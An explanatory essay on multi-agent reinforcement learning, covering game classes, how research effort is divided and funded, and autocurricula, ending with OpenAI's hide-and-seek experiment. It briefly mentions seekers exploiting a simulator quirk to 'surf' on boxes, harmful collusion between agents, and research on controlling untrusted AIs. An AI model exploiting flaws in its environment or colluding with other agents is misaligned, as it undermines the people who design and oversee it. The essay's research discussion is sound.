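# Multi-agent learning: why it is studied less than single-agent learning, and which settings matter for AI safety

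## Single-agent and multi-agent learning, and the kinds of games

Multi-agent learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents whose results depend on the actions of other agents, which may also be learning. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot, a driver, or a firm setting prices. The field combines two older subjects, reinforcement learning and game theory. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward over time. Game theory studies decisions whose outcome depends on the choices of several parties. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) lists electric vehicle charging and security patrols at Los Angeles airport among the practical uses of multi-agent systems.

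### One learner: the Markov decision process

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process (MDP). For example, the learner might be a robot that carries parcels around a warehouse. At each moment, the robot is in a *state*, such as its position and battery level, and chooses an *action*, such as moving north. A *transition rule* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. The robot also receives a *reward*, a number for what it has just done, such as 10 for a delivery and −1 for each step. The robot learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action based on what it observes.

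The aim is to make the expected sum of future rewards as large as possible, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 81% of its face value. The model also assumes that the transition rule and the rewards stay the same while the robot is learning. This assumption will be very important later.

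Under that assumption the robot has a definite task. Every MDP has at least one fixed policy, with no randomness, that does as well as any other policy from every starting state. Some methods reliably find such a policy. In the best known, Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate a little towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and shrinks its corrections at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the true values. The best policy is then to pick the action with the highest estimate in each state.

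### Several learners: the Markov game

An MDP models a single learner, so any other robot in the warehouse has to be treated as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called this a "solipsistic view" and brought a more general model, the Markov game, into machine learning. A Markov game still has states, but each agent has its own set of actions and its own reward. The next state and every agent's reward depend on the state and the actions of *all* the agents, rather than on the state and *one* action as in an MDP. The same action in the same state can therefore have different consequences, depending on what the other agents do. If two robots face each other in a narrow aisle and the first moves forward, it advances one square if the second waits, but they collide if the second also moves forward.

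A Markov game with one agent is an MDP. Littman thought of his model as a generalisation of the MDP before he learned that game theorists already studied it as "stochastic games". He recounts in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that the first convergence results for these games date from 1953, four years before the MDP.

### A target that moves

The stag hunt, a simple game from game theory, shows how dependence on others affects learning. Each morning, two hunters separately decide whether to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4, but a hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 regardless of what the other does.

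Suppose the other hunter goes for stag with probability p. Hunting stag is then worth 4p on average and hunting hare is worth 3, so stag is the better choice when p is above 0.75. For example, stag is worth 3.6 at p = 0.9 but only 2 at p = 0.5. The best choice therefore depends on what the other hunter is likely to do, even though the rules stay the same.

A hunter who learns from experience might judge stag by its average return so far. After 100 mornings with a partner at p = 0.9, that average is about 3.6. If the partner's p then drops to 0.5, the earlier returns, though accurate at the time, keep the average above 3 for roughly another 60 mornings. On each of those mornings the hunter gets about 2 from stag instead of the 3 it would get from hare. If the partner learns in the same way, a hunter who switches to hare gives the other a reason to switch too.

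Non-stationarity means that the value of an agent's actions changes as the other agents change their behaviour. Randomness alone does not produce it. A partner who flips the same coin every morning is unpredictable on any given day, but the odds stay the same, so a learner can treat that partner as part of the environment. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that single-agent methods suffice whenever the others are not learning. When the others do learn, the proofs that guarantee convergence in an MDP no longer apply, because they assume a stationary environment. The best policy becomes a *best response*, the policy with the highest return given what the others are doing, and it changes when their behaviour changes. Their survey sorts the remedies by sophistication, from ignoring the problem, through discarding old experience, to modelling how the other agents reason.

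### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In the stag hunt, both hunting stag is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switched to hare would get 3 instead of 4. Both hunting hare is another, because a hunter who switched to stag would get 0 instead of 3. In a third, each hunts stag with probability 0.75, which leaves the other indifferent between stag and hare. If players may randomise, every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium.

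An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good. Two hunters who settle on hare keep getting 3 each, even though another equilibrium would give them 4 each. The concept also doesn't help a hunter choose between the two equilibria. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) argue in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a Nash equilibrium has "no prescriptive force" and at best identifies the conditions under which learning can stop.

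### Three classes of game

How much trouble other agents cause depends on how far the agents' interests agree. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three classes of games. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

In a **common-interest game**, whatever is better for one agent is better for all. Two drivers who meet on an unmarked road are in this position:

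| | Keep left | Keep right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The drivers' interests don't conflict, but they can still crash if they don't settle on the same convention. If one controller steered both cars, the game would become a single-agent problem. The number of joint actions would still grow rapidly with the number of agents, however. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions.

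In a **zero-sum game**, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In matching pennies each player shows one side of a coin, and the row player wins if the two sides match:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A player who chooses predictably loses here. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each option with probability one half. The sensible aim in a game with two such players is the *minimax* policy, which does as well as possible against its worst-case opponent.

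Littman tested what happens to a learner that lacks this idea, using a toy version of soccer on a four-by-five grid. He trained two policies with ordinary Q-learning and two with minimax-Q, a variant that assumes a worst-case opponent. All four won over 99% of their games against an opponent that moved at random. He then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The Q-learning policies won no games against their challengers, because ordinary Q-learning produces deterministic policies and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. The minimax-Q policies won 35.0% and 37.5%, where a fully trained one should break even. The ranking changed with the opponent: against a hand-written one, a Q-learning policy had won 76.3% of its games, more than either minimax-Q policy, because its defence happened to suit that opponent.

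In a **mixed-motive game**, interests partly agree and partly conflict. The most famous is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 3p on average and defecting yields 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting therefore yields 1 + p more, which is positive for any p. In a single round, trusting the other player only increases the gain from defecting, whereas in the stag hunt it was a good reason to hunt stag. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it gives each player 1 when both could have had 3. Games like this, in which each agent gains by not cooperating but all lose if none cooperate, are called social dilemmas.

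The stag hunt is also a mixed-motive game, though a mild one. Both hunters most prefer to share a stag, but if one gets a hare and the other gets nothing, each would rather be the one with the hare.

### Why pure conflict is rare

Dafoe and colleagues argue that games of conflict, such as chess and poker, are an exception. Their evidence is a catalogue of the simplest possible games, drawn up by the game theorists Robinson and Goforth. In each game, two players have two actions each, so there are four outcomes. A player who is never indifferent can rank four outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. Swapping the rows or the columns of the payoff table does not change the game, so each game appears four times among the 576, leaving 144 distinct games.

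For each of the first player's rankings, exactly one of the second player's 24 possible rankings is its reverse, so one game in 24, or 6 of the 144, is pure conflict. Likewise, the two players' rankings are identical in another 6. The remaining 132 games are mixed.

This count covers possible games, and real situations are not a random sample of them. Dafoe and colleagues say they believe that pure conflict is also rare in the real world. Their point about a third player seems to me stronger than it looks, because it doesn't depend on counting games.

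With three or more players, complete conflict among all of them is impossible unless some are indifferent or the players are split into separate two-player conflicts in which nobody else can intervene. For example, if Ben's and Cara's interests are both opposed to Ann's, a change that helps Ann hurts both of them, so they share an interest in preventing it. Even two players may no longer be in pure conflict if one can accept a small loss to give the other a larger benefit. Machine-learning research nonetheless leans towards conflict, judging by the citation patterns that Dafoe and colleagues examined.

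The same paper introduced the name *cooperative AI* for research on helping people and machines improve their joint welfare. This research takes the agents' basic preferences as given, unlike work on alignment, which is about matching what an AI system pursues to what its principal wants. The principal is the person or organisation the system acts for. Agents with wholly opposed interests have no joint welfare to improve, so cooperative AI is about the other two classes of game.

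### Why "learn the best policy" is no longer one task

An MDP has a policy that does at least as well as every other, but in many Markov games no policy does so against all opponents. The two obvious substitutes, minimax and Nash equilibrium, both have problems outside zero-sum games. Minimax leads to overly cautious play. In the stag hunt, a minimax player always chooses hare, because the worst payoff is 3 with hare and 0 with stag. Nash equilibrium often fails to single out an answer. *TMGBench* (2024), a test of strategic reasoning in language models built on the 144 games, reports that if players may not randomise, 108 of the games have exactly one equilibrium, 18 have two and 18 have none. Littman came to doubt whether games that are not zero-sum can be "meaningfully solved".

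There is a further complication, which Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, illustrate with this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down gives the row player a higher payoff than Up in either column. But if the game repeats and the row player keeps choosing Down, an attentive column player will answer with Left, and the row player will get 2 a round. If the row player keeps choosing Up, the column player will learn to answer with Right, which is better for both players and gives the row player 3 a round. A learner that only chooses the best action against the column player's current behaviour will never discover this, because it will always choose Down.

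Shoham and colleagues found that researchers had been pursuing at least five different aims, often without saying which. These aims differ in what counts as learning well. For example, two copies of a learning program might play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and end up defecting every time, earning 1 point each per round.

On the *computational* agenda, learning is a way to calculate some property of a game, such as an equilibrium. Fictitious play began in 1951 as such a method. Each simulated player counts how often the other has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as the other's strategy, and plays the best reply to it. By this standard the two programs succeeded, because they found the equilibrium of the single round. They could be faulted only for being slow.

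The *descriptive* agenda is about how people, animals or organisations actually learn when they interact. The programs are judged by whether they behave much like human subjects in a laboratory, not by how many points they earn.

Researchers on the *normative* agenda look for learning rules that are in equilibrium with each other. Each side's move is its choice of learning rule, and two rules are in equilibrium if neither side could gain by switching while the other kept its own. Two rules that always defect meet this condition, but if one rule would respond to patient cooperation, the other side has a reason to switch to a rule that cooperates patiently. Shoham and colleagues knew of only one study of this kind.

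In the *prescriptive, cooperative* agenda, a designer controls all the agents but has to let each adapt on the spot, as in a network of local controllers. If the designer wants the largest total, the programs have failed, because together they earn only 2 points a round out of a possible 6. Equilibrium hardly matters because the agents cannot depart from the algorithm they are given.

That leaves the *prescriptive, non-cooperative* agenda, which asks how one agent should learn to earn a high reward against a given class of opponents. The program does the right thing against an opponent that always defects. But it earns only about 1 a round against tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, while steady cooperation would earn 3. Whether the program learns well by this standard therefore depends on which opponents it is likely to meet.

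Even within this last agenda, the choice of performance measure can decide the result. A popular measure is *regret*, the difference between what an agent earned and what the best single action would have earned against the same sequence of moves by the opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more against any fixed sequence of moves, so a learner with no regret must always defect. Regret doesn't account for how the opponent would have responded had the agent cooperated. Powers and Shoham proposed stricter requirements. A learner should earn nearly the best possible reward against a chosen class of opponents, at least the guaranteed minimum (within a small margin) against anyone else, and good results against copies of itself. The first algorithm they proved to meet all three requirements did so with a chosen class of opponents whose strategy never changes. Later versions covered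 opponents that react to recent moves, and games with more than two players.

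## How research is divided, and why it favours single agents

People who complain that AI researchers neglect multi-agent learning may mean that the field has few papers, that it gets a small share of AI research, or that it studies the wrong games. These claims need separate evidence, because a field can produce thousands of papers and still be a small share of AI research.

Many papers have been published on multi-agent research. The field has had its own annual conference, AAMAS, since 2002, and surveys of it were published even earlier. Dafoe and colleagues trace the work to the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers simulated groups of simple agents to see what collective behaviour would arise. In the 1990s and early 2000s, researchers turned to problems that inherently involve many parties, such as auctions, disaster response and negotiation. In more recent work, agents learn to communicate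 and collaborate.

Whether multi-agent learning makes up a small share of research depends on which research is counted. The available figures cover only parts of the field, namely citations in machine-learning papers and safety publications from three AI companies.

### Which games machine learning cites

Dafoe and colleagues compared how different fields divide their attention among games of common interest, mixed motives and conflict. They sorted multi-agent papers into these three classes by keyword, using terms such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional", and then looked at which of these papers other researchers cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10–15% of multi-agent citations were to work on conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers.

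By this measure, machine learning leans towards conflict about 2.5 to 7.5 times as heavily as the other two fields. But 85–90% of its multi-agent citations still went to work on other topics, so the figures don't show that most multi-agent work in machine learning is about conflict.

The method is also crude, and Dafoe and colleagues call their keywords a "rough proxy". A paper that mentions chess may be about search algorithms rather than conflict. Citation counts also give more weight to famous work, and a paper that cites a Go program only for its training method still adds to the total for conflict. The analysis dates from 2020, before companies began to sell agents built on large language models. Even then, Dafoe and colleagues saw a shift towards cooperative games, such as the card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked, and towards mixed-motive subjects, such as alliances and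 tax policy.

Whether conflict is the wrong thing to study depends on the purpose of the research. Research on zero-sum games can't directly show how to produce cooperation, but its methods may still be useful in other games. For example, researchers developed counterfactual regret minimisation for poker, and others later used it to improve results in mixed-motive games.

Games of pure common interest, like zero-sum games, also draw research effort away from mixed-motive games. Dafoe and colleagues note that Panait and Luke's 2005 review of cooperative multi-agent learning mostly covered pure common interest, although Kraus had urged researchers in 1997 to study mixed motives as well. Shifting effort away from chess and poker would therefore do little for research on social dilemmas or bargaining if all of it went into teams with a shared goal.

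### Safety papers at three AI companies

For safety research there is a more direct count. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper qualified if it was on a company's website or its first author worked there, and if it could help developers build AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. Each paper went into the one category that suited it best. A coding error had left some papers out of the first version, and the corrected version has 80:

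| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model's internal workings) | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Five smaller categories together | 11 | 14% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

Delaney and colleagues warn that the zero understates the companies' work on multi-agent risks. Their search relied partly on keywords in titles and missed *Melting Pot 2.0*, which describes a DeepMind test suite for cooperation and similar tendencies. DeepMind also has a team for game theory and multi-agent research, which doesn't describe its work in terms of safety. Delaney and colleagues name four relevant papers dated 2022 or 2023 that fell outside their rules. Adding them would give 4 papers out of 84, or about 5%, slightly more than the 4%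 for research on power-seeking. Looser rules would also have let in more papers on other subjects.

Putting each paper in only one category also hides some multi-agent work. In research on *debate*, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Delaney and colleagues treat debate as a way of enhancing human feedback, which is its purpose, but the method depends on how the two systems behave towards each other.

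Stein-Perlman (2024) shared the study on the forum LessWrong, where readers criticised its data. One of them, Arthur Conmy, reported that the study had missed about half of Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability and had put two unrelated papers in that category. A co-author replied that Conmy had looked at draft labels from a language model, and that the final version put both papers in other categories. He accepted that the search had missed papers but declined to add them, because correcting only one company's list would make the comparison inconsistent.

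The complaint was about interpretability, but a search that missed half of one company's output in such a prominent category could easily have missed multi-agent papers, whose titles are less likely to mention safety. Stein-Perlman added that counting papers ignores their quality. Another reader suspected that researchers outside the companies had written more than 90 papers just on *unlearning*, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model. If so, the count is a poor guide to safety research as a whole. It is still evidence that the three companies rarely presented multi-agent work as part of their safety research.

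### What experts would fund

A survey from the following year produced very different results. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated each area they knew from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. *Importance* was how far they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). *Tractability* was how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to give each area a "promise" score out of 25.

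Three multi-agent areas came near the top:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
| Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 8 |
| Safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions | 4.57 | 3.86 | 17.63 | 11 |

The exact ranks are unreliable because each average rests on only six or seven ratings. If one respondent had rated the importance of multi-agent metrics one point lower, that area would have dropped from 7th to 10th. Respondents also chose which categories to rate according to their expertise, so people who work on multi-agent systems probably supplied many of these ratings and may have favoured their own field. But the same bias could have raised any other area's score, and most areas scored lower.

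The survey and the company count don't contradict each other, because the survey measures opinion about where money would help and the count measures past output. A lack of earlier work may even be one reason experts expect another $10 million to achieve a lot. A count of zero can also become outdated quickly. The company count also included no papers on controlling untrusted AIs, research that tries to limit the harm a model could do even if it acted against its developer's wishes. By 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reported that Google DeepMind had endorsed this approach.

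### Why single agents came first

One explanation for the imbalance is that AI researchers have had the wrong picture of intelligence. Dafoe and five co-authors made this criticism in a 2021 *Nature* commentary, *Cooperative AI*, which called on scientists to "reconceive artificial intelligence as deeply social". Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter contrasted their proposal with the usual aim of building autonomous systems, which typically involves a non-social environment. According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), the commentary also says cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research.

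The charge is too strong for AI as a whole, which has decades of multi-agent research that several of the same authors had catalogued a year earlier. It is more accurate for mainstream machine learning, though researchers there had practical reasons to start with single agents, and to choose zero-sum games when they added a second player.

**Zero-sum games have a solution that researchers can compute.** Take matching pennies, but let the row player win 2 instead of 1 when both coins show heads:

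| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 2, −2 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

If the row player shows heads with probability x, its average payoff is 2x − (1 − x) = 3x − 1 when the column player shows heads, and −x + (1 − x) = 1 − 2x when the column player shows tails. Raising x increases the first payoff and decreases the second, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at x = 0.4. The row player then gets 0.2 a round on average, whatever the column player does. By a similar calculation, the column player can keep the row player's average to at most 0.2.

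With more actions, the same calculation becomes a *linear program*. The task is to find the probabilities that make v as large as possible while keeping the average payoff at least v against each of the opponent's actions. Computers can solve such problems in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the payoff table. Chess and Go are far too large to write out as a table, but the same kind of solution exists for them, so researchers know what they are trying to approximate.

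The solution has two other convenient properties, which Dafoe and colleagues also mention. It comes with a worst-case guarantee, like the 0.2 above. And if a game has several equilibria, a player can take its strategy from any of them without knowing which one the opponent has chosen. The second property fails in the stag hunt, where a hunter who chooses the stag equilibrium gets nothing if the other chooses the hare equilibrium.

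**Zero-sum games also have an obvious score.** Researchers can score a program by how it does against the opponent that is worst for it, even though its results can vary from one opponent to another, as they did in Littman's soccer game. In a symmetrical game, a program that breaks even against its worst opponent has the best score possible.

In a mixed-motive game the worst case is a poor guide, and the average depends on the co-players. Suppose researchers test two programs in 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before. One program always defects, and the other plays tit-for-tat, copying its co-player's last move. Their average points per round are:

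| | Co-player always cooperates | Co-player plays tit-for-tat | Co-player always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 5 | 1.04 | 1 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 3 | 3 | 0.99 |

If 60% of the co-players always cooperate and the rest play tit-for-tat, the defecting program averages 3.42 points a round and wins. If only 40% always cooperate, it averages 2.62 and loses to tit-for-tat, which gets 3 in both cases. The choice of co-players therefore determines which program wins. The organisers also have to decide whose points matter. Against a co-player that always cooperates, the defector earns the most for itself, but the pair gets 5 points a round, whereas tit-for-tat and the same co-player would get 6. This question doesn't arise in a chess tournament, because chess is zero-sum.

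**Single-agent learning was already hard.** Agents that meet unfamiliar others in an open environment need to learn, and for a long time machines couldn't learn well from images, speech or text. A robot that can't recognise a pedestrian, for example, can't make much use of a theory of who should give way. Dafoe and colleagues say that progress in some multi-agent areas had been slow because the problems were inherently complex. They saw the advances of the 2010s in vision, language and reinforcement learning as a reason to return to cooperation.

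AI companies also worked on single agents first. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) says the past decade was spent making individual models more capable, helpful and safe. It adds that most safety evaluations still examine models in isolation.

**Few multi-agent systems were in use.** Trading algorithms and software that sets fuel prices were exceptions, but a typical language model answered one person at a time, and researchers had few real interactions between AI systems to observe. Simulations are only a partial substitute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that multi-agent failures often emerge unexpectedly and are hard to demonstrate in a laboratory. A company can test one model for dangerous answers before release, but to test for failures between systems, it would also have to guess which other systems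 the model will interact with.

**A company gains little from making its systems safe when they interact with other companies' systems.** For example, a hotel chain's booking agent and a travel agency's agent, built on different developers' models, might together cause thousands of false bookings that neither would have caused alone. If one model had caused the damage by itself, customers and regulators would know which developer to blame, but here each developer can blame the other. Delaney and colleagues argue that this weakens reputation and regulation, two of the three incentives they considered.

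Research on the problem can also require rival companies to work together, at least to test their models against each other. Delaney and colleagues mention the cost of coordination, the protection of trade secrets and possible antitrust concerns. None of these rules out cooperation. Companies may cooperate on standards when the public benefits, and the leading developers already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body.

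The third incentive, usefulness, instead favours multi-agent research, because customers will pay for agents that work well with others. How much of the safety problem this incentive covers depends on who the other agents belong to.

### One principal or many

Since 2025, real multi-agent systems have become less scarce, though unevenly. The Singapore Consensus distinguishes agents that all serve one user or goal from agents that serve different users or goals. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is of the first kind, as it can hand parts of a task to subordinate agents. The Consensus also gives examples of the second kind, including social media bots, financial traders and OpenClaw agents, a type of AI agent that became popular in 2026. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, most current cases are teams run by a single principal,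 but systems with several principals are beginning to appear.

Agents that work for one principal are meant to be in a common-interest game. If someone asks a programming tool to repair an app, one agent might look for the fault, another write the new code and a third test it. The Singapore Consensus lists ways such a team can still fail, such as unsafe delegation, unreliable communication and errors that spread from one agent to the next. But the user can judge the whole team by whether the app works. The company that sells the tool is responsible for every agent in it, and loses customers if the agents get in each other's way. Most of the obstacles that held back multi-agent research are therefore weaker in this setting.

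The obstacles remain for the hotel's and the travel agency's agents. The hotel wants a high price and the agency a low one, though both prefer a booking to none. Even if each agent does exactly what its principal wants, the two may fail to agree, or may agree on something that harms the hotel's other guests. The result has no single score, and neither company alone is accountable for it.

Dafoe and colleagues call these the "vertical" and "horizontal" sides of coordination. Alignment is vertical because it concerns the relation between an agent and a principal whose wishes take priority. Horizontal problems arise between several principals whose wishes all count. Dafoe and colleagues argued in 2020 that research on alignment and human–machine interaction had given too little priority to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment, which matter most for horizontal problems.

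This gap seems to have persisted since agents based on language models arrived. The Singapore Consensus says that developers do not currently train these agents for strategic interaction with competing or hostile agents. It also says that multi-agent reinforcement learning has made progress against coordination failures, conflict and harmful collusion, but that nobody has yet applied these techniques to the most advanced AI systems. For agents with different principals, part of the missing research is therefore testing whether existing methods work on language models.

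### The 2026 funding call

In June 2026 Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government research agency, announced a joint call for proposals on the multi-principal case, worth up to $10 million and supported by Google.org. The Cooperative AI Foundation says the call is meant to fill gaps that the market will leave, and one selection criterion is whether a market, coordination or incentive failure makes a commercial solution unlikely.

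Google DeepMind lists four priorities:

- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces;
- the science of agent networks, including how groups gain new capabilities and how they fail;
- the infrastructure that agents would use to establish identity, reputation and commitments;
- methods for monitoring large numbers of agents and limiting the harm they do together.

Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory work, or $300,000 to $1 million for larger projects, over one to two years. Companies could join as partners, but only universities and other non-profit bodies could lead a project. Applications closed on 8 August 2026. The funders expected to name the recipients in the autumn, and the press appears not to have reported any awards by early October.

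If every project received the maximum, $10 million would pay for ten of them. The experts in the 2025 survey had about the same sum in mind when they judged what two years of extra money could achieve in a single area, but the call has to spread it over several.

For comparison, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds independent research on keeping advanced AI under control and acting as intended, had £27 million for about 60 projects in February 2026, an average of £450,000 each (Computer Weekly, *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*). Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts the total at about $34 million, more than three times the maximum for the multi-agent call. OpenAI's $7.5 million alone is three quarters of that maximum. The two funds overlap somewhat, since the Alignment Project also covers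 economics and game theory, and neither figure includes what the companies spend on their own research.

Support for new researchers is much smaller. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers each student $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, plus $600 for wellbeing and productivity. It doesn't cover tuition or living costs, so a student who wants to work on cooperation between AI systems must first find a university or another funder that will.

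## Whether intelligence needs other agents to learn from: two views

Researchers at DeepMind have defended two views. One is that other agents are part of the environment, and a good enough learner will cope with them as it copes with the rest of it. If so, the field's focus on single agents does little harm. The other view is that a learner needs other agents to become intelligent in the first place, in which case the field has neglected something essential.

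### Other agents as a source of problems

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the first view with a one-player version of the board game Go. The player places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places white stones in the way, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

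The general argument has five steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to adapt to many different and complex environments.
2. A learner that has mastered its environment stops improving, so it needs a supply of new challenges.
3. Researchers can't supply them fast enough, because building an environment is slow work, much like designing a video game. Leibo and colleagues call this bottleneck the "problem problem".
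4. Learners that interact supply challenges to each other. When one changes its strategy, the others' best responses change too, and their adjustments give the first one something new to learn.
5. Under some conditions the challenges keep getting harder, and the learners accumulate skills.

In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that a researcher arranges to make learning easier. An *autocurriculum* is a sequence that the learners generate themselves.

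Step 4 relies on the difference between choosing a strategy and being able to carry it out. Suppose a soccer team starts keeping all its players near its own goal. Its opponents may see at once that they should shoot from a distance, but learning to do so accurately could take months. A single change in one side's strategy can therefore require the other side to spend a long time learning.

A reinforcement learner normally has to give up some reward to try unfamiliar actions. When its co-players keep changing, it can explore just by pursuing reward, because its old actions stop working and the best available action is often one it has rarely used. On this view, this non-stationarity keeps agents learning, although it also undermines convergence proofs.

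Step 5 is the least secure. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that mostly plays rock gives way to one that plays paper, then scissors, then rock again, and nobody gets better. Self-play can fall into the same loop if a program loses the ability to beat its earlier versions, so designers usually train it against many old versions as well as the latest one. In very large games, though, self-play seems to keep producing new strategies. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences that human experts use, and later replaced some of them with its own variations.

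Other animals compete too, but only humans have reached the Moon. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the difference is an exceptionally long cultural memory, which lets people pass on what they have learned instead of relearning it. They also think that cooperation creates its own challenges. For example, a village that shares a fishery needs rules against overfishing, then someone to enforce the rules, and then some check on the enforcers. Even so, they say that autocurricula alone will perhaps not generate enough variety to solve the problem problem.

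Steps 2 and 3 are also open to objection. A solitary mathematician doesn't run out of problems, and a program can make an environment harder as the agent improves, without a second player. Other agents may be a convenient and plentiful source of challenges, but the argument doesn't show that they are the only one.

### Hide-and-seek

In the best-known demonstration of an autocurriculum, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them.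 The seekers received the opposite reward.

The agents got no reward for touching boxes or ramps. They nonetheless went through six stages:

| Stage | New behaviour | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters out of boxes | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there | About 110 million |
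| 5 | Seekers "surf" to the shelters on top of boxes | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building a shelter | Later still |

Surfing exploited a quirk of the simulator that let agents propel themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. A seeker could climb a locked ramp onto a box, hold on to the box, and ride it across the play area. Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last.

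The sequence fits step 4 well, because each team's solution became the other team's next problem. To test whether any agent with enough practice would have learned to use the boxes, Baker and colleagues trained other agents without the game and rewarded them for reaching situations they had rarely been in. When only new box positions counted, a single agent moved the boxes a lot. When the boxes' rotation and speed also counted, or everything the agent could observe, it moved them much less. Most of the possible new situations were then trivial, and a researcher would have had to pick out the interesting ones by hand. In hide-and-seek this wasn't necessary, because moving a box only helped if it affected who could see whom.

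The evidence that the agents became more capable in general is weaker. Baker and colleagues tested them on five new tasks in the same simulated world, and compared them with the novelty-seeking agents and with agents that had no earlier training. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks, including locking a box and then returning to the starting point. They did slightly worse than the novelty-seekers at keeping count of boxes that moved out of sight.

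The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. Although hiders had built shelters over hundreds of millions of games, they learned this task slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch, and ended up no better at it. Baker and colleagues believe that the agents' skills were too entangled to separate and reuse. The result is a problem for the first view, since step 1 defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to many environments. The game also probably had no seventh stage, because its strategy space is limited.

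Baker and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. Their only special provision for other agents was to let the part of the system that predicts future rewards see the whole play area during training. The hide-and-seek experiment therefore supports the claim that other agents provide useful problems, but it gives little reason to think that learners need special methods to solve them.

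### Treating others as agents

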